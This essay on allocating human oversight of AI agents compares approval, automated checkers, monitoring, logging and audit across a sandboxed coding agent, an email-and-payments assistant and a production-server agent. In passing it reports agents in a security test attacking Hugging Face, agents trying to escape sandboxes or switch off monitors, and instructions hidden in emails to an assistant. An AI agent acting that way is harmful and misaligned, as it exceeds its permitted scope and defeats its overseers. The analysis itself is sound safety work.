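OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, uses a similar scheme. It asks the user before taking actions with real-world consequences, makes them watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk jobs. Amazon's platform for building agents can also hand an action back to a person, who can correct it or add information. This improves on a yes-or-no prompt because a user who notices the wrong recipient can fix the address.

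The hard part is deciding when an agent has earned more freedom. Bengio and colleagues advise developers to use performance data, but don't say how much is enough. A company can collect plenty of data on common actions but may never have enough on rare ones. If an agent restores a database twice a year and succeeds every time for five years, the company can be 95% confident only that the agent's failure rate is below 26%. Requiring approval for each restore interrupts someone only twice a year, so there is little reason to relax the requirement.

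Earned autonomy also depends on who assesses the agent's record. If a user approves a bad email without reading it and nobody complains, the agent's record improves. Someone other than the approver has to check a sample of the actions, or the company may give the agent more autonomy only because its supervisor was careless.

### Stakes, reversibility and affordances

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* asks which agents need software that follows their actions, flags anything unusual, and either stops the agent or calls a person. Its authors include employees of OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub, which would have to bear some of the cost. They propose three criteria:

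| Criterion | Stronger case for detection | Weaker case for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Handles sensitive data, affects someone's health, or can alter critical code | Schedules meetings or summarises text |
| Reversibility | Moves money, deletes data or sends messages | Works in a sandbox, or through a service that allows some actions to be undone |
| Affordances (what its design lets it do) | Chooses and combines its own tools, and remembers earlier sessions | Follows a fixed procedure with fixed tools |

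Autonomy matters mainly in the last row, since an agent that chooses its own tools has more freedom in how it works. Partnership on AI expects failures in such agents to be subtler and to spread from one step to the next. It therefore wants checks before and during an action, and across the whole sequence of actions.

These criteria are more useful than a single autonomy score, but an action's place in the table can change. A deletion is reversible if there is a recent backup. An email is irreversible once sent, but a mail program that holds every message for ten minutes gives the user time to cancel it. Companies can often make an action easier to undo, and that may cost less than supervising it.

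The TrustX framework, by Liu and colleagues, ties stricter controls to greater autonomy more directly. It sorts agents into three risk tiers, and full autonomy alone is enough to put an agent in the highest. The lowest tier requires documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. The middle tier adds controls such as limits on behaviour, a kill switch and closer monitoring, and the highest adds controls such as outside validation.

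Liu and colleagues' framework scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve risk measures, and a 3 on any one of them puts an agent in the highest tier. This rule is meant to prevent an average from hiding a serious risk, which is sensible, but it also hides large differences between agents. By a rough scoring, a coding agent that runs alone all night in a sealed sandbox would average about 1.5, while an agent that can change a company's live servers would average about 2.25. Both land in the highest tier, the first because it is autonomous and the second because it can do irreversible damage. The tiers would not help a company with only one outside expert decide which agent to send the expert to.

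### The dispute over human approval

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic argues that the law should not require people to approve every action an agent takes. It says such rules would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, since experienced users stop approving actions and intervene when they need to. It wants regulators to ask whether people can monitor an agent and step in. In a later Anthropic experiment, testers approved 86% of dangerous commands. That result supports the case against mandatory approval better than the study's usage data, which shows what people preferred but not whether it was safe.

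Anthropic sells agents, which are worth more to customers who don't have to keep stopping to approve things. But its *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) acknowledges that agents with less oversight have more room to misread what a user wants.

There are two good replies to Anthropic. First, its evidence comes mostly from programmers, who can test an agent's work before releasing it. Anthropic concedes that the shift away from approval may be slower or look different where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Second, its alternative is hard to enforce. An inspector can tell from a complete log whether a person approved each payment, but it is much harder to establish whether that person was "in a position" to intervene. A narrow rule, such as requiring approval for payments above a certain amount, would avoid most of the friction and still be easy to inspect.

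Mitchell and co-authors took a much stricter position in 2025. According to Anthropic's summary, they argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risk grows with autonomy. The argument is most convincing for an agent with wide access, because each decision a person hands over is one less chance to catch a mistake. A ban also has the practical advantage of not depending on an estimate of how many mistakes a monitor would catch.

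An agent can be fully autonomous and nearly harmless. Feng and colleagues give the extreme example of an unsupervised agent with only a calculator, and a coding agent in a well-sealed sandbox is a more useful example. They also argue that developers choose how autonomous an agent is and needn't increase its autonomy whenever its abilities improve. Because developers can limit autonomy case by case, this weakens both the argument for a general ban and the excuse that dangerous autonomy is an unavoidable result of progress.

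Some legal scholars doubt that people can oversee agents at all in many settings. In *Regulating AI Agents*, three of them argue that oversight is difficult when agents work at "superhuman speed and scale", especially when many agents interact. An automatic kill switch works only if someone has anticipated the emergency, and a rollback works only if there is a safe earlier state to return to. A person can press a stop button in an emergency that no one anticipated, but they have to notice the problem first. An agent that deletes five records a second will delete 300 if the person takes a minute to react.

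Courts are slower still. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) complain that the law deals with agents' conduct slowly and after the fact. They mention that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over incidents that included the July attack on Hugging Face. They propose software that links each agent to a legally responsible person and checks its actions against the relevant contracts and laws as it works. They are promoting their own design, and they list testing it in practice among the open questions.

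Slow human reactions are a good argument against relying on a person to watch an agent, but they matter less for other kinds of oversight. An automated checker can keep up with the agent, and a company can make the agent wait for a person before the few actions that need one. If the agent paused only before irreversible actions, which made up 0.8% of Anthropic's sample, it would stop about 16 times in 2,000 actions.

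Much of the dispute disappears if only some actions need approval. Anthropic objects to requiring approval for every action, but its own product advice recommends personally reviewing high-stakes changes. The remaining disagreement is over whether software can take a person's place. If a checker makes every decision and nobody looks at its results, a person could intervene in theory but has no reason to do so. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. A checker whose results nobody reviews would not meet that requirement, though the article doesn't settle how closely people must watch.

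### Three agents and what each one needs

Stakes, reversibility, reach, freedom of method and track record are enough to allocate supervision sensibly for most agents. The table applies them to three hypothetical agents. The starting point is a developer who approves every command from a coding agent, with an ordinary log and no other supervision.

| | Overnight coding agent in a sealed test environment | Assistant that sends email and buys things | Agent with access to production servers |
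|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Rises: a written goal and a test of success | Little change: most jobs are too small | Rises: any change outside the written procedures |
| Per-action approval | Falls to zero | Falls for reading and drafting, stays for sending and paying | Falls for diagnosis and simple restarts, stays for risky changes |
| Automated checker | Little change: the seal does most of the work | Rises: every message and payment | Rises: every change |
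| Background monitoring | Rises slightly: escape attempts and computing costs | Rises slightly: unusual spending or messages | Rises most |
| Logging | Rises: all actions, until the code has passed review | Rises, but without copies of private email | Rises: all actions, stored where the agent can't reach them |
| Audit | Rises: all code before release | Rises: payments and a few sent messages | Rises: every change at first, then a sample |

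### The overnight coding agent

This agent works for eight hours on a copy of the company's code, with invented customer records. It has no network connection and no real passwords. It can choose any method and may take 2,000 actions before anyone reviews them.

Nobody needs to approve those actions, because if the agent ruins everything it can reach, the company deletes the copy and loses only a night's work. Zheng and colleagues apply a similar principle at the "eyes on" level of their scale, where people must approve an agent's actions unless the agent can reverse them or the company has some other way to limit the harm.

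The developer's time is better spent before and after the run than during it. Ten minutes spent defining a clear goal and a test of success could prevent eight hours of work on the wrong problem. In the morning, someone has to review the code as carefully as a colleague's before the company releases it. Even a long record of good work wouldn't justify skipping that review for code that handles passwords or payments. A poor record is a reason to give the agent smaller jobs, so that the reviewer has less to read at once.

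The only remaining reasons to monitor live are to stop an agent that is stuck and running up a large bill, and to make sure that the environment really is sealed. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a cybersecurity test, so a test environment isn't necessarily sealed. The monitor should run outside the environment, where the agent can't switch it off. Blycha and colleagues describe an NVIDIA platform that uses separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave its sandbox.

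### The assistant with an inbox and a payment card

The assistant mostly does short jobs its user has asked for, so it is less autonomous than the coding agent. But it is mainly for sending messages and moving money, which are both irreversible by Partnership on AI's criteria.

Suppose an AI assistant takes 100 actions a day, made up of 92 searches, lookups and drafts, six emails and two purchases. If each approval takes 30 seconds, approving everything would take the user 50 minutes a day, which would leave little point in having an assistant. Approving only the emails and purchases would take four minutes. Each approval request should show the full message and recipient, or the item, seller and price, and let the user correct these details.

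Even good approval prompts are not enough. In Yan's experiment, people who were asked to approve every action stopped only 60% of the actions that went beyond the request. A payment card with a $100 monthly limit caps the loss from bad purchases at $100 a month, no matter who misses them. An automated checker should also examine everything that leaves the account, because strangers can put instructions to the assistant in their emails.

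Live monitoring adds less here, because an alert that arrives after an email has been sent is too late. Making the user watch the assistant work in the inbox, as Operator does, might prevent some mistakes, but it takes more of the user's time than approving the finished message. Monitoring is more useful for spotting patterns, such as a sudden run of purchases from the same shop.

The user can require approval less often as the assistant's record grows, starting with routine replies to people the user already knows. If the assistant writes four of these a day, the user would need about 300 correct ones in a row, or 75 days, to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 go wrong. Being equally confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 go wrong would take about two years. An error rate of 1 in 100 is probably good enough for replies like "Thanks, see you at three". But even after two years of correct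 routine replies, the user would know very little about how the assistant handles a fake invoice.

An audit can be as simple as the user checking the card statement every month and reading a few sent messages. The log needs to record recipients, amounts and approvals, but it doesn't need a copy of every private email, since the originals are in the mailbox.

### The agent on the production servers

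The production agent keeps an online shop running. When something fails, it reads the error messages and follows a procedure the engineers wrote, such as restarting a service. It may work for only five minutes at a time and has little choice in how it does the work, but a mistake could take the whole shop offline or destroy its order records.

The agent still shouldn't ask for approval of everything. Reading an error message changes nothing, and if the agent had to wake an engineer before restarting a crashed service, the shop would stay closed for longer. But an engineer should approve each deletion, each change to the database's structure and each change to anyone's access. For an especially dangerous change, the company could borrow the EU's rule for biometric matches and have two engineers check it separately. An automated checker should examine the remaining changes, and the company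 should give it written limits, since checkers are much less reliable when they have to infer them.

Background monitoring is more useful here than for the other two agents, because many server faults get worse over minutes, which leaves time to limit the damage. The company can also slow the agent down so that the monitor has time to detect a fault. Suppose the shop runs on 50 servers and the agent has to change a setting on all of them. If it changes one, waits ten minutes and continues only if the error rate stays normal, a bad change reaches about 2% of customers instead of all of them. The wait matters little for a routine change, but it may be too long during an outage, and an engineer would have to decide whether to skip it.

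The monitor also needs safe ways to intervene. Shutting the agent down halfway through a database change might leave the shop worse off than letting it finish. Bengio and colleagues describe an IBM framework that first limits how fast an agent can use its tools, then cuts off access to sensitive resources, and uses a kill switch only in critical cases. They also cite a Google Cloud proposal to group an agent's actions so that people can undo each group as a whole.

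Once an agent has a good record with one type of action, it should no longer need approval for that type. An agent that restarts services 500 times a month soon produces enough evidence to judge its restarts, but that evidence doesn't show whether it can safely restore a database.

### What more autonomy changes

The coding agent runs longest and has the most freedom, yet it needs the least supervision while it works. The production agent needs the most, although its runs are short and it has little freedom. A company that allocated supervision by autonomy alone would have someone watch the coding agent's sandbox overnight and leave the production agent unsupervised on the shop's servers.

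Autonomy does matter when the other criteria stay the same. If the engineers let the production agent choose how to fix outages, they could no longer compare its actions with a written procedure, and it would have many more ways to break the shop. They would need to approve its plan for each major repair, give the checker more detailed limits and have the agent make its changes in smaller stages. Letting the coding agent run for two nights instead of one would mainly increase the bill and the amount of code to review.

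An agent can also need much more supervision without becoming more autonomous. If someone gives the overnight coding agent a password for the live database, its model, instructions and freedom to choose its methods stay the same, but there is no longer a case for leaving it alone. Liu and colleagues advise companies to reassess an agent whenever its abilities, tools or setting change. In the password example, the company should reassess the agent when someone connects it to the live database, before it runs any commands.
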